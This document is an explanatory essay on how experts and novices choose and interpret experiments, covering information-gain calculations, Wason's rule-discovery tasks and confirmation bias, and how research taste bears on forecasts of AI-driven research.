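# Expert and novice experimentation: what the cognitive science of scientific discovery shows

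## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The cognitive science of scientific discovery is the study of how people use experiments to find explanations, including how they think of possible explanations, decide what to try, and change their minds when they see the results. Psychologists have worked on it on and off since the 1950s, mostly by giving students small puzzles in the laboratory and occasionally by studying real scientists. One question in the field is whether experts reach answers with fewer experiments than novices, and if so, why.

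Two researchers with the same problem and equipment both get the right answer, one after three experiments and the other after six. The first researcher may have known more at the start, and so had fewer explanations to rule out. She may have picked more informative experiments, or inferred more from each result. Her three experiments may have been bigger than his six. Or she may have been lucky, since anyone who tries explanations in a random order will sometimes hit the right one early.

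It matters which of these is true because knowledge of a field takes years to build up and may be of little use in another field, while skill at designing experiments, if it exists apart from that knowledge, should carry over to other fields.

### Searching two spaces

Much of the research treats science as a kind of search through a "space", meaning a set of possibilities. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, argued that a scientist works much as a chess player does when choosing a move or a physician does when making a diagnosis. All of them face more possibilities than they could check, so they rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding where to look next.

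The hypothesis space is the set of explanations a person could consider for what they are studying. The experiment space is the set of experiments they could run on it. Suppose a houseplant has yellow leaves. The hypothesis space includes too much water, too little light, a lack of nitrogen, a pest, and combinations of these. The experiment space includes moving the plant to a window, watering it half as often, and feeding it. People search both spaces, and each search guides the other. An owner who suspects overwatering has a reason to water less, and if the plant doesn't recover, they look for another explanation. An owner with no suspicion can still start in the experiment space, changing things to see what happens until a pattern suggests a hypothesis.

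The idea goes back to a model that Simon and Lea published in 1974, which Dunbar and Klahr (1988) describe in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*. Some psychologists had studied science as problem solving, and others as concept learning, where a person looks at examples and has to work out the rule that sorts them. Simon and Lea showed that one system could do both. In their account, a concept learner searches a space of rules and a space of instances. The rules considered so far help determine which instance to look at next, and whether that instance fits the concept helps determine how to change the rule. Several researchers then replaced rules with hypotheses and instances with experiments, and Dunbar and Klahr built a model of discovery on that basis.

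Some accounts use more than two spaces. Simon's own list also included spaces of problems, phenomena, representations and instruments. In *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, Schunn and Klahr (1995) split each of the original spaces in two. They separated choosing how to describe the data from explaining it, and choosing a kind of experiment from choosing the settings within that kind. With the houseplant, deciding to grow two cuttings side by side is a choice of kind, and how much water each cutting gets is a setting. Two spaces are enough for most purposes, but the finer split shows that an expert may need fewer experiments because they know a better kind of experiment, which a novice could not find by adjusting the settings of a worse one.

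### Domain experts, task experts and novices

The word "expert" can cover both knowledge of a subject and years of practice at designing experiments. A psychologist who studies memory has both when designing a memory experiment. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, separated the two by recruiting different kinds of people. A domain expert is a researcher experienced in the area the problem comes from. A task expert is a researcher experienced in designing experiments, but in another area. A novice has neither kind of experience, and in most studies is an undergraduate.

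An earlier study by Shraagen, which Schunn and Anderson describe, makes the division concrete. Shraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola, as compared with Pepsi and a house brand. Academics who worked on the psychology of the senses were the domain experts. Academics from other parts of psychology were the task experts, and psychology undergraduates were the novices. (There was also a group of graduate students, somewhere in between.)

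In such a design, if domain experts do something that task experts don't, it probably depends on knowing the area. If both groups of researchers do something that the undergraduates don't, it is probably a general skill that comes with scientific training.

The "probably" is needed in both cases. People can have a general skill but lack the knowledge to use it. For example, "follow up surprising results" is good advice in any science, but a result can only surprise someone who expected something different, so a capable experimenter may look unskilled in an unfamiliar area. Professors also differ from undergraduates in ways other than training. Schunn and Anderson warn that comparisons with scientists often mix up general intelligence with knowledge of the field.

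They add that expertise grows gradually from undergraduate to graduate student to professor. Some skills, such as calibrating a particular instrument, are useful only in one area of one science, while others, such as avoiding confounded variables (two things that change together, so that nobody can tell which one mattered), are useful everywhere.

### Three ways to save an experiment

Knowing more beforehand can reduce the number of experiments a person needs. When a car won't start, an owner who remembers leaving the headlights on goes straight to the battery. An equally skilled neighbour who doesn't know about the headlights may check the fuel and the starter motor first. The owner has a better prior, which is the set of probabilities a person gives the hypotheses before the experiment.

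Another way is to choose a more informative experiment. For example, a lamp at the end of a chain of eight extension cords might stay dark because one of the cords is dead. One person looking for the dead cord plugs the lamp in at the end of the first cord, then the second, and so on until it fails to light. This takes a little over four tests on average and seven at most. Another person starts at the end of the fourth cord. If the lamp lights, the fault is in the last four cords; otherwise it is in the first four. By halving the remaining cords each time, this person always finds the fault in three tests.

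Both people in the garden knew the same things at the start, so the saving comes entirely from the choice of test. But the person who checks cord by cord still wins when the dead cord is the first or second, so a single race would prove very little. Showing which method is better takes many races, or a calculation of what each test can be expected to reveal.

An experimenter can also learn more from each result. Two people follow the same recipe and get the same bad loaf. One sees only that the bread went wrong, guesses that it needs more yeast, and tries again. The other, who has baked for years, notices the pale crust and tight, gummy crumb and decides on two corrections: a hotter oven and a longer rise.

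Prior knowledge narrows the hypothesis space before the search begins. Choosing a good experiment means searching the experiment space. How many hypotheses a person can then rule out depends on how well they interpret the result.

*You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on experimentation and AI, draws part of the same distinction. It separates "exploration quality", which is choosing better experiments, from "modelling efficiency", which is getting more general insight out of a given observation, and notes that people sometimes call both "sample efficiency". It also lists throughput, or running more experiments faster, which speeds up research without reducing the number of experiments needed.

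In a real expert, the three savings are hard to separate. Someone who knows which explanations are still plausible can more easily pick a test that distinguishes them. Knowledge also affects how people read results. According to the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), what experts know changes what they notice, so they see patterns that novices miss. Finding only that experts ran fewer experiments would therefore not show why. To identify the cause, researchers have to hold something fixed. They can give all participants the same hypotheses and observe which experiments they choose, or give them all the same results and compare the conclusions they draw.

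The cause of experts' advantage also affects how far it extends. If experts do better because they already know the likely answers, their advantage should shrink on problems nobody knows much about yet, which are common in research. The advantage is more likely to last on those problems if it comes from choosing or interpreting experiments well.

### What "fewer experiments" leaves out

The number of experiments a scientist has run depends on what counts as one experiment. Many scientists use factorial designs, in which a single experiment covers every combination of several variables. With three variables at two levels each, the experiment has eight conditions, and with 20 people in each condition it collects data from 160 people. Five simple experiments, each comparing two groups of 10, would collect data from only 100. The researcher who uses the factorial design therefore looks five times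 as efficient if we count experiments, but wasteful if we count the data collected. The factorial design may still be the better choice because it can reveal that one variable matters only when another is present, which experiments that each vary one thing against a fixed background can miss.

Schunn and Klahr note that complex experiments are more likely to be informative but are harder to design and interpret. Novices who run many small experiments may therefore be acting sensibly, given what they can understand.

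An experimenter may be short of money, time, or material, as when a chemist has only a few milligrams of a rare compound. When time is short, the scheduling of the experiments matters as much as their number. If every experiment takes a week, the first of the two researchers described at the beginning needs three weeks, because each of her three experiments depends on the result of the last. The second runs his six in two batches of three, so he finishes in two weeks despite running twice as many.

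*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments. It measures skill by the computing time a researcher, human or AI, needs to reach a given score. A system that needs 10 hours on a chip where a human expert needs 20 has a compute multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that this measure applies to experiments run one at a time on one chip. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas adding chips only allows more experiments per round, so the two are not simply interchangeable.

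Their measure usefully fixes the result to be reached before counting the experiments needed to reach it. Otherwise, someone who stopped after one experiment and announced the wrong answer would count as the most efficient experimenter. But the measure doesn't separate the three ways of saving experiments, so a system could get its multiplier by knowing more, choosing experiments better or interpreting results better.

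### Why the question matters for AI, and what kinds of evidence bear on it

Machine-learning experiments run on scarce and expensive chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments and other research work, such as generating training data. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main limit on how far automation could speed up their field. Forecasts therefore depend on how many experiments a better researcher would need. Forecasters call the skill of making progress with fewer experiments research taste. The question has become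 pressing because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027.

The evidence comes from several sources, each with different strengths. Researchers can use mathematics to calculate how informative an experiment would be for someone with given beliefs, which provides a standard for judging people's choices but doesn't describe what they do. Laboratory tasks offer control and many participants, and the psychologist usually knows the right answer, but the problems are artificial and the participants are mostly students. Giving professional scientists and students the same problem can help separate knowledge of an area from general skill, although few scientists will take part in such a study. Debugging is a useful middle case because programmers do it for a living, and a researcher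 can plant the fault and count the tests. Observers in working laboratories see real problems and real surprises, but they cannot rerun a project with a novice in charge, and one laboratory may be unlike the next. Historical notebooks can preserve the order in which a scientist tried things, sometimes day by day, but only for a handful of people who are famous because they succeeded. Researchers can run language models on the same task hundreds of times under conditions they set, allowing comparisons that nobody could run on people, but a model's training data may have included the task or its answer.

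## How informative an experiment can be, and whether people choose the informative ones

A mechanic can replace one part of a dead machine or four parts at once, and will learn something either way from whether it starts. In the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians worked out how to calculate which option the mechanic can expect to learn more from. Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that an experiment's value is the reduction in uncertainty the experimenter can expect from it, measured with a formula from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Psychologists later borrowed the calculation. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019) explain in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* that some psychologists use it only as a standard for judging people's choices, while others think the mind does something like it.

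### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The calculation starts from a list of hypotheses and the probability a person gives each one. The entropy of the list, written H, measures how uncertain the person is:

H = Σ p(h) × log₂(1 / p(h))

Here h is a hypothesis, p(h) is its probability, and Σ means summing over all the hypotheses. Log₂ counts doublings, so log₂ 8 is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when someone is certain, 1 bit when there are two equally likely hypotheses, 2 bits when there are four, and 3 bits when there are eight.

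The result of an experiment changes the probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the new ones:

p(h | a) = p(h) × p(a | h) / p(a)

Here a is an outcome, p(a | h) is the probability of that outcome if h is true, and p(a) is its overall probability given everything the person believes. p(h | a) is the probability of h after the person has seen the outcome. Putting these new probabilities into the first formula gives H(a), the uncertainty that remains after outcome a.

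Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the last step is to average over the possible outcomes, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The result is the expected information gain of an experiment x:

EIG(x) = H − Σ p(a) × H(a)

This time Σ sums over outcomes. A single result can leave a person less certain than before, as when a test rules out the illness a doctor was nearly sure of, but the average reduction in uncertainty over all outcomes is never below zero.

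### One faulty part in eight

Suppose a machine has eight parts and won't run because exactly one of them is faulty. A newcomer has no idea which, so she starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. She can replace any number of parts with good ones and see whether the machine runs.

If she replaces one part, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the machine runs and her uncertainty drops to zero. Otherwise seven suspects remain, and her uncertainty is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The expected information gain is 3 − (7/8 × 2.81), or 0.54 bits. If she replaces four parts, four suspects remain whether or not the machine runs. Her uncertainty is then 2 bits, so she gains 1 bit.

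An experienced mechanic knows that the pump, one of the eight parts, causes half of all failures in this machine. He gives the pump a probability of 1/2 and each of the other seven parts 1/14, so his uncertainty is 2.4 bits before he tests anything.

His best first test is to replace the pump alone. He gains a full bit from that test because he considers both results equally likely, while the newcomer would gain only 0.54 bits. If the pump is fine, he continues with the other seven parts, each time splitting the remaining probability as evenly as he can, regardless of how many parts are on each side. The table gives the average number of tests for each combination of knowledge and method. The newcomer's figures are the same as for the eight extension cords earlier.

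| | One part at a time | Halving the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (3 bits to find) | 4.38 | 3.00 |
| Experienced mechanic (2.40 bits to find) | 2.93 | 2.43 |

People who know more have fewer bits to find, and people with a good method get more bits from each test. In this example, knowledge and method save almost the same number of tests, since an experienced mechanic with a poor method needs 2.93 tests and a newcomer with a perfect method needs 3.

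As the table also shows, a test with two possible outcomes can't yield more than 1 bit on average, so no strategy built from such tests can average fewer tests than there are bits to find. The newcomer who halves is already at that limit, and choosing different parts to replace can't bring her average below three tests. To do better, she would need to know more or have a different kind of test. If the faulty part is heavier than the others and she has a balance, she can weigh three parts against three. The balance can tip left, tip right or stay level, and with three possible outcomes per weighing, she can always find the faulty part in two weighings.

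Careless testing also reduces the information gained. A test of half the parts that gives the right answer nine times in ten yields 0.53 bits, about as much as a perfectly reliable test of a single part.

The experienced mechanic's advantage depends on his being right about the pump. On a new model where all eight parts fail equally often, his pump-first method takes 3.5 tests on average, half a test more than the newcomer needs.

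### Guessing games and the four-card problem

Twenty Questions resembles the problem of the eight parts, since a player has to find one item among many by asking yes-or-no questions. In a 1966 study by Mosher and Hornsby, which Coenen and colleagues describe, six-year-olds tended to ask about one candidate at a time ("Is it Bill?"). Eleven-year-olds and adults more often asked about a feature that many candidates share, such as wearing a hat. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) cites a study by Ruggeri and colleagues in which adults' first question was on average very close to the best possible one.

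People look much worse in the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, K, 2 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether it is true that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break this rule, so the logical answer is A and 7. About 4% of people choose exactly those two, and many psychologists took this as evidence that people reason badly.

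Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, instead calculated how much each card would help someone decide whether the rule holds or the letters and numbers are unrelated. The result depends on how common the two properties in the rule are. Their example is the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. Asking a healthy person whether they have eaten tripe could refute the claim, but few people eat tripe, so the answer will almost certainly be no and the asker will learn little. Asking a sick person is more promising if sickness is also rare, because a yes would be a striking coincidence unless the claim were true.

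Oaksford and Chater assumed that people treat both properties as rare, and compared the resulting values with the choices of 845 people in 34 versions of the task.

| Card | Average share of people turning it over | Average expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A (vowel) | 89% | 0.76 bits |
| 2 (even) | 62% | 0.20 bits |
| 7 (odd) | 25% | 0.09 bits |
| K (consonant) | 16% | 0 bits |

The order is the same in both columns. This is only suggestive, because four cards have few possible orders, so the two could match by chance, and the match depends on assuming rarity, which is a strange assumption to make about even numbers. The argument for it is that people approach the cards with a habit suited to the world outside the laboratory, where most properties in causal claims are rare. Better evidence came from experiments that varied how common the properties were. Coenen and colleagues report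 that people were more likely to pick the cards that could falsify the rule when told that both properties were common, as the calculation predicts.

Evans and Over argued that the account used the wrong standard of rationality, and Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis would agree with logic. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure answers Evans and Over's objection and that their own assumptions are reasonable. In their later review, *Optimal data selection*, they revised the model and concluded that some version of it still explains the task best.

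### Experiments on causes

Turning over a card is a limited kind of experiment. Psychologists get closer to laboratory work when they let people intervene on a system by setting one variable and observing the others.

In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003), Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed participants cartoon aliens, some of whom could read others' minds. Participants first watched which aliens had the same thoughts and guessed who was reading whom. Then they put a thought into one alien's head and watched where it spread. They worked out the connections much better when they could intervene than when they only watched.

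It is less clear whether they chose the best alien. A model that calculated expected information gain over every possible pattern of connections predicted their choices badly. A model that did well compared only the pattern a person already favoured, simpler versions of that pattern with some links missing, and no connections at all. So people seem to have chosen good tests of their own first guess, which are not necessarily good tests for finding a pattern they hadn't thought of.

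In 2015, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink let people make a series of interventions on systems whose causes worked only some of the time, and paid them for learning each system's structure. The successful participants behaved most like a model that maximises information rather than expected score or the chance of being right. In the best model, people also forgot much of the earlier evidence, and made up for this by staying close to the structures they already favoured. Someone who forgets in this way can choose an informative experiment and still need to repeat it later.

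Choosing informative experiments does seem to go with getting the right answer, at least in children. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children aged five to eight had to find out which of three structures connected three variables. Older children chose more informative interventions, and children who chose more informative interventions were more likely to find the right structure. Older children are presumably also better at interpreting the results, so better choices may not be the only reason for the correct answers.

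### Recognising a good question and inventing one

In most of these studies the psychologist supplies the list of possible tests, whereas a scientist has to think of them. Rothe and colleagues measured what difference that makes, using a version of the game Battleship. Three ships, each two to four squares long, are hidden on a grid of 36 squares, which allows about 1.6 million arrangements. The researchers showed 40 people 18 partly uncovered boards and let them ask one question about each board in ordinary English, if a single word, number or coordinate could answer it.

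People asked sensible and varied questions, such as how long the blue ship was or whether two ships touched. These questions provided an average of 1.26 bits of information, compared with 0.75 for asking what was on a particular square. But the most informative questions were rare, and how informative a question was correlated only weakly (0.16) with how often people asked it. One excellent question was where the top left end of the purple ship lay, since the answer is one of many squares and can also give clues to the ship's length and direction. Only four people thought of it on a board where it would have helped a great deal.

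Rothe and colleagues then gave 45 other people six of these questions for each board and asked them to rank the questions from best to worst. The correlation between people's rankings and expected information gain was 0.89. It was 0.87 in a third experiment, in which 41 people received the answer to their top question and earned money for filling in the board.

People were poor at inventing the best question but very good at recognising it. Rothe and colleagues argue that laziness can't explain this, since the incentives were much the same in the first two experiments and unmotivated people would have ranked the questions badly too. They argue instead that the number of possible questions is effectively infinite, so people stop searching once they find one that is good enough.

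This may matter a good deal for experts, although the participants were ordinary people recruited online. If the hard part is thinking of the experiment, a scientist who has seen hundreds of designs could have a large advantage without being any better at comparing two of them. That advantage would also come from knowledge, but of experiments rather than of the likely answers.

### Bits are not the only measure of usefulness

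Someone about to make a decision may care more about the chance of being right than about the number of bits. Probability gain measures the expected increase in the chance that one's best guess is correct. For the newcomer with the eight-part machine, a single test raises that chance from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4, whether she replaces one part or four. Replacing four is therefore better only if she can run more tests before guessing.

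No single measure describes people's choices in every task. Coenen and colleagues report that probability gain best described people's choices when Nelson and colleagues compared several measures in 2010, in a task where people looked up features of an object in order to classify it. In the Battleship rankings, the number of mistakes an answer would save in filling in the board did best. It predicted individual choices better than information gain for 36 of the 45 people in the first ranking experiment. An earlier study with a similar game had found the reverse, and Bramley and colleagues found that information gain did best.

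This weakens any claim that people are optimal experimenters, because a researcher who can pick the measure afterwards will often find one that fits. It is less of a problem when comparing experts with novices, provided the researcher fixes the goal in advance. The goal matters because a physician, for example, has good reason to prefer a test that could change the treatment over a more informative one that couldn't.

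### The cost of thinking and the next test but one

Five variables can be causally connected in 29,281 different ways, even if causal loops are ruled out. If all of these structures were equally likely, a person would face nearly 15 bits of uncertainty. To find the best experiment, they would have to imagine every outcome of every intervention under every structure, which nobody does in their head. Expected information gain reflects how many experiments a good choice saves, but not the effort of making that choice.

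One reply is that shortcuts can get most of the benefit. Someone with two candidate structures can find a link where they differ and test it. Coenen and colleagues report that this can closely mimic the full calculation. *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015) goes further, with a simple model in which people change their current idea bit by bit, without keeping probabilities for all the alternatives. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared science to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, plank by plank. The model fit what people did in the paper's two experiments, where they learned systems of three and four variables fairly well but did poorly when there was a lot of random noise.

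People also adjust how hard they think. In 2015 Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis asked people to intervene on three-variable systems to decide which of two structures was correct. Participants mixed informative choices with positive tests, which try cases where the effect should occur if a hypothesis is true. They relied more on positive tests under time pressure. They shifted towards informative choices after practice problems on which positive tests usually revealed nothing and cost them money. So a person who experiments inefficiently in a quick game may be able to do better when more is at stake. An experiment that takes a month deserves more thought than one that takes a second, because working out the best one-second test can easily take longer than running a few poor ones.

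Another difficulty is that the usual calculation scores each experiment by itself, though an experiment's value may lie in what it makes possible later. Suppose a machine has either fault A or fault B, with equal probability, and a meter reads positive for A and negative for B. There is a one-half chance that someone has swapped the meter's leads, which would reverse the readings. Measuring the machine alone gives no information about the fault, because each reading is equally likely under either fault. Checking the meter on a good battery alone gives none either, but doing both identifies the fault. A person who looked only one test ahead would see no value in either test, and would choose any other that yielded even a tenth of a bit.

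Looking further ahead solves the problem, but the number of possible sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Adding the state of the meter to the list of things to find out is often easier, and checking the meter then gives a full bit of information. With the eight parts, looking only one test ahead works as well as planning further, because always choosing the most informative next test gives the lowest possible average number of tests. In real research, where instruments need calibrating and methods need developing, looking only one test ahead could do much worse. *The Psychology of Question Asking*, a recent review by Raz and Kenett, similarly treats inquiry as a repeated process.

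### When the truth is not on the list

A person needs a list of hypotheses to calculate a probability for each one. Suppose the machine is dead because of a loose cable, which the newcomer hasn't considered. She replaces parts 1 to 4, then 5 and 6, then 7, and the machine stays dead each time. By her calculation, each test has yielded a full bit, and she is now certain that the fault is in part 8. She used the most efficient method there is, but her answer is wrong because the cable wasn't on her list.

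Replacing part 8 would reveal the mistake, but the expected information gain of that test is zero because she is already certain. Bayes' rule can't help either, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

She could have reserved some probability for other causes, for example by giving 4% to "something else" and 12% to each part. The same three results would then have raised "something else" to 25%, and replacing part 8 would be worth 0.81 bits, so she would do it. This works because she knows that if the cause is "something else", replacing parts won't help. A biologist who allows for a mechanism nobody has thought of usually can't predict what it would do in the next experiment, and so can't apply the formula.

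The source of the list therefore matters, but the formula does not cover it. Coenen and colleagues discuss one model, HyGene, in which people recall explanations that fitted similar past cases, and their working memory capacity limits how many they can consider at once. In this model, experience improves the list itself. The experienced mechanic may think of the loose cable because he has seen one before. But when a kind of failure is new to everyone, his memory could just as easily fill the list with familiar but wrong explanations.

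People can also ask good questions without a list of hypotheses. A visitor asks a friend where to eat without first assigning probabilities to restaurants, and a child may shake a new toy with no hypothesis about what is inside. Expected information gain is hard to apply to such cases, though much research begins this way.

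## Rule-guessing tasks and the habit of testing for a yes

The newcomer in the last example tested efficiently and still went wrong, because the loose cable wasn't on her list. Six years before his four-card problem, Peter Wason devised a puzzle that puts people in much the same position. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), he gave it to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time.

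Each student saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and was told that they fitted a simple rule the experimenter had in mind. The student then wrote down another three numbers, with a reason for choosing them, and the experimenter said whether they fitted. Students could try as many triples as they liked, but the instructions asked them to use as few as possible and to announce a rule only when highly confident. If the rule they announced was wrong, they continued until they found the right one, gave up or passed 45 minutes. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

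One 19-year-old began with 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted, and she announced that each number was two more than the last, which was wrong. She tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, which was wrong too. After 3-10-17 and 0-3-6 she announced that the gaps were equal, which is nearly the same rule. She then tried 12-8-4, the only triple in her session that didn't fit, and announced that the rule was to keep adding the same number. Her tenth triple, 1-4-9, was the first with unequal gaps. It fitted, and she gave the right rule.

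Another student found the rule after testing nine triples and announcing a rule only once. She got a "no" for 6-4-2 on her fourth try, and then dropped one condition after another, testing 2-6-8, which has unequal gaps, and 1-17-23, which has no even numbers.

Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. Ten more got it on their second announcement, and 21 had it by the end. Those who were right the first time had tried an average of eight triples before announcing, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong. Judged by the number of experiments before the first answer, the students who got it wrong would therefore seem more efficient.

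### Positive tests and confirmation bias

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. Psychologists came to call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in a way that favours the hypothesis one already holds.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students had shown only a tendency to run positive tests, which means trying triples that fit their own hypothesis. A student who thinks the numbers rise by two runs a positive test when she tries 20-22-24. She may be hoping for a "yes" or trying to prove herself wrong, but the triple is the same either way. Whether it can refute her hypothesis depends on how that hypothesis relates to the true rule, which she doesn't know.

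The table shows the five possible relations for the hypothesis "rises by two". A negative test is a triple that should not fit the rule if the hypothesis is correct.

| True rule | The hypothesis | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | lies inside the rule | 6-8-10 fits; no positive test can refute | 2-4-7 fits, which refutes |
| Three even numbers | overlaps the rule | 1-3-5 doesn't fit, which refutes | 4-6-2 fits, which refutes |
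| Consecutive even numbers | is too broad | 1-3-5 doesn't fit, which refutes | No negative test can refute |
| Decreasing numbers | shares nothing with the rule | Every positive test refutes | 9-5-1 fits, which refutes |
| Rises by two | is correct | Cannot refute | Cannot refute |

In the first row, every triple that rises by two is also an increasing triple, so positive tests always get a yes. When the hypothesis is too broad or only partly overlaps the rule, it covers some triples that the rule excludes, so a positive test can get a no. The fourth row can't arise in Wason's game, because 2-4-6 fits both the rule and any sensible first guess. Wason deliberately chose a rule that would put most people in the first row.

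By the measure from the last section, someone who thinks "rises by two" and "any increasing numbers" equally likely should expect to learn nothing from testing 6-8-10 and one full bit from testing 2-4-7. But a student who has thought of only one rule and feels sure of it expects to learn nothing from any triple. Her difficulty may come from considering too few hypotheses as much as from choosing poor tests.

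### When testing for a yes is the better choice

Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease. A doctor's hypothesis predicts that a particular 100 people have it, and 60 of them do. If she examines someone predicted to have the disease, her chance of finding a counterexample is 40 in 100. If she examines anyone else, her chance is 40 in 900, or one-ninth as high.

Klayman and Ha worked out the general case. When the hypothesis covers the same share of cases, s, as the thing it is meant to explain, the two chances are related like this:

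chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − s) / s

Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute whenever s is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that this is usually the case, since people mostly try to explain uncommon things and rarely take a hypothesis seriously if it covers far too much or too little. In Wason's task, the rule does describe something uncommon, because only about one triple in six is increasing. But the hypothesis that the numbers rise by two covers far too little, because such triples are a tiny fraction of the increasing ones.

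So positive testing is often a good way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong, and using it isn't evidence of confirmation bias. People may still be biased toward their own hypotheses, though. Cowley and Byrne, in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, found that people readily tried to falsify a hypothesis when it belonged to an imaginary participant. The logic of a test doesn't depend on whose hypothesis it is, although people may also have reason to think a stranger's guess is more likely to be wrong than their own.

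### Asking for two rules

In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed only how they presented the problem. Every triple was either a "DAX" or a "MED", and participants had to find the rule for each. DAX triples were the increasing ones and MED triples were the rest, so an answer of "MED" gave the same information as Wason's "no". Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt report in *When Falsification Fails* that 60% of participants gave the right DAX rule at their first announcement, compared with 21% in Wason's original study. When a later team used a harder version of the puzzle, 88% of participants solved it with two named rules, compared with 21% with one.

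Participants in Tweney's study ran even fewer negative tests than usual, and instead ran positive tests of two hypotheses. Someone who believes that a MED is any triple that doesn't rise by two might try 1-2-3, expecting a MED, and learn that it is a DAX. That result also refutes their idea of a DAX, even though they weren't trying to disprove it.

Telling people to look for refutations was much less useful. In earlier experiments by the same team, participants given that instruction produced more triples that could refute their hypothesis, but they solved the puzzle no more often. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses didn't help either.

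### Simulated worlds

Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Tweney designed a task closer to research than a number puzzle is. Carruth (2008), in *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, describes their 1977 study. Students fired particles across a computer screen that showed triangles, squares and discs, some bright and some dim. The dim objects stopped the particles, but the first screens suggested that the triangles did. About half the students formed the triangle hypothesis, and these 20 then chose, ten times, which of two further screens would test it better.

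About 70% of the time, the students chose the screens that the researchers had classed as confirming. Whether they were told to test the hypothesis (seven students), confirm it (seven) or disconfirm it (six) made no significant difference. But a positive test could refute the triangle hypothesis in this world, because the hypothesis only overlapped the truth. For example, a particle fired at a bright triangle went straight through. The 70% therefore shows that the students preferred positive tests, not that they were trying to avoid evidence against the hypothesis.

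With six or seven students in a group, only a very large effect of the instructions would have shown up. Carruth repeated the choice of screens with 159 people, after excluding those who answered inaccurately. Some of them learned that the effect was common, or that missing a case would have serious consequences. Both make negative tests more attractive, but these people chose positive tests as often as everyone else. People seem to choose positive tests out of habit, without checking whether they suit the conditions. Experience may change this habit more than advice does, since players in the causal game described earlier moved away from positive tests once those tests had cost them money.

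In 1978 Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney set a harder task, in which participants had to discover the laws of motion for 27 objects spread over nine screens. Half the participants had extensive training in the logic of falsification, but most participants still tested for confirmation. The few who readily dropped a hypothesis when a result contradicted it ended up further from the laws than when they started.

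Garavan and colleagues followed this up with 20 science students and 55 objects. They told ten of the students to think of several hypotheses and try to refute them. These students reported mostly doing so, but they understood the laws less well at the end than the ten who had no such instructions. One of them correctly suspected that something invisible surrounded a white rectangle. He fired a particle through the rectangle from close by, saw no deflection and soon gave up the whole idea, although he had refuted only a detail of it. The invisible field was there, but it deflected only particles that came from outside it.

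With ten people in each group, the size of the harm is very uncertain. The result still counts against the simple advice to refute as much as possible, particularly early on, when every hypothesis is crude and almost any result will contradict part of it.

The students in this study ran between 39 and 197 experiments, and those who ran more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.44). In Wason's study, students who tested more triples tended to do better. These results are compatible because Wason's students decided when to stop, so a low count often meant they had stopped too early, whereas everyone in the simulated world worked for two hours, so a low count meant more time on each experiment. Thinking longer may have helped, or students who were already lost may have run more experiments. The correlation comes from only 20 people, so we can't tell which explanation is right, and the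 true figure could be close to zero.

### Prior knowledge, noise and cost

People attempting Wason's puzzle have almost nothing to go on except the example, 2-4-6, which misleads them. Suppose the experimenter had picked it at random from all the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 20 that fit his rule. It would be one of 1,140 possibilities if the rule were "any increasing numbers", but one of only 16 if the rule were "rises by two". By Bayes' rule, seeing 2-4-6 would then favour the narrower rule by about 71 to 1, so the students' first guess was sensible.

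If a machine had picked 2-4-6 at random from all possible triples and it happened to fit, the example would favour neither rule. Carruth describes a 2002 study by Van der Henst and colleagues that gave some participants the impression that the example had been produced this way. Of these, 55% succeeded, compared with 24% of those who received the example in the usual way. Presenting the numbers as a salesman's results also raised success, from 4% to 29%, presumably because people already know to look for a rising trend in sales.

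The answers in Wason's game are also always correct, so a single unexpected answer can refute a hypothesis. When measurements contain errors, an unexpected result is only evidence against a hypothesis, and a successful prediction is some evidence for it. Klayman and Ha show that the case for positive tests still holds if one first subtracts the errors that even the best possible hypothesis would make. A surprising success for an unlikely hypothesis can then change a person's mind more than a failure they expected. Experimenters also add noise of their own. Some of Garavan's students tried to repeat an experiment, fired from a slightly different place without noticing, and couldn't make sense of the results.

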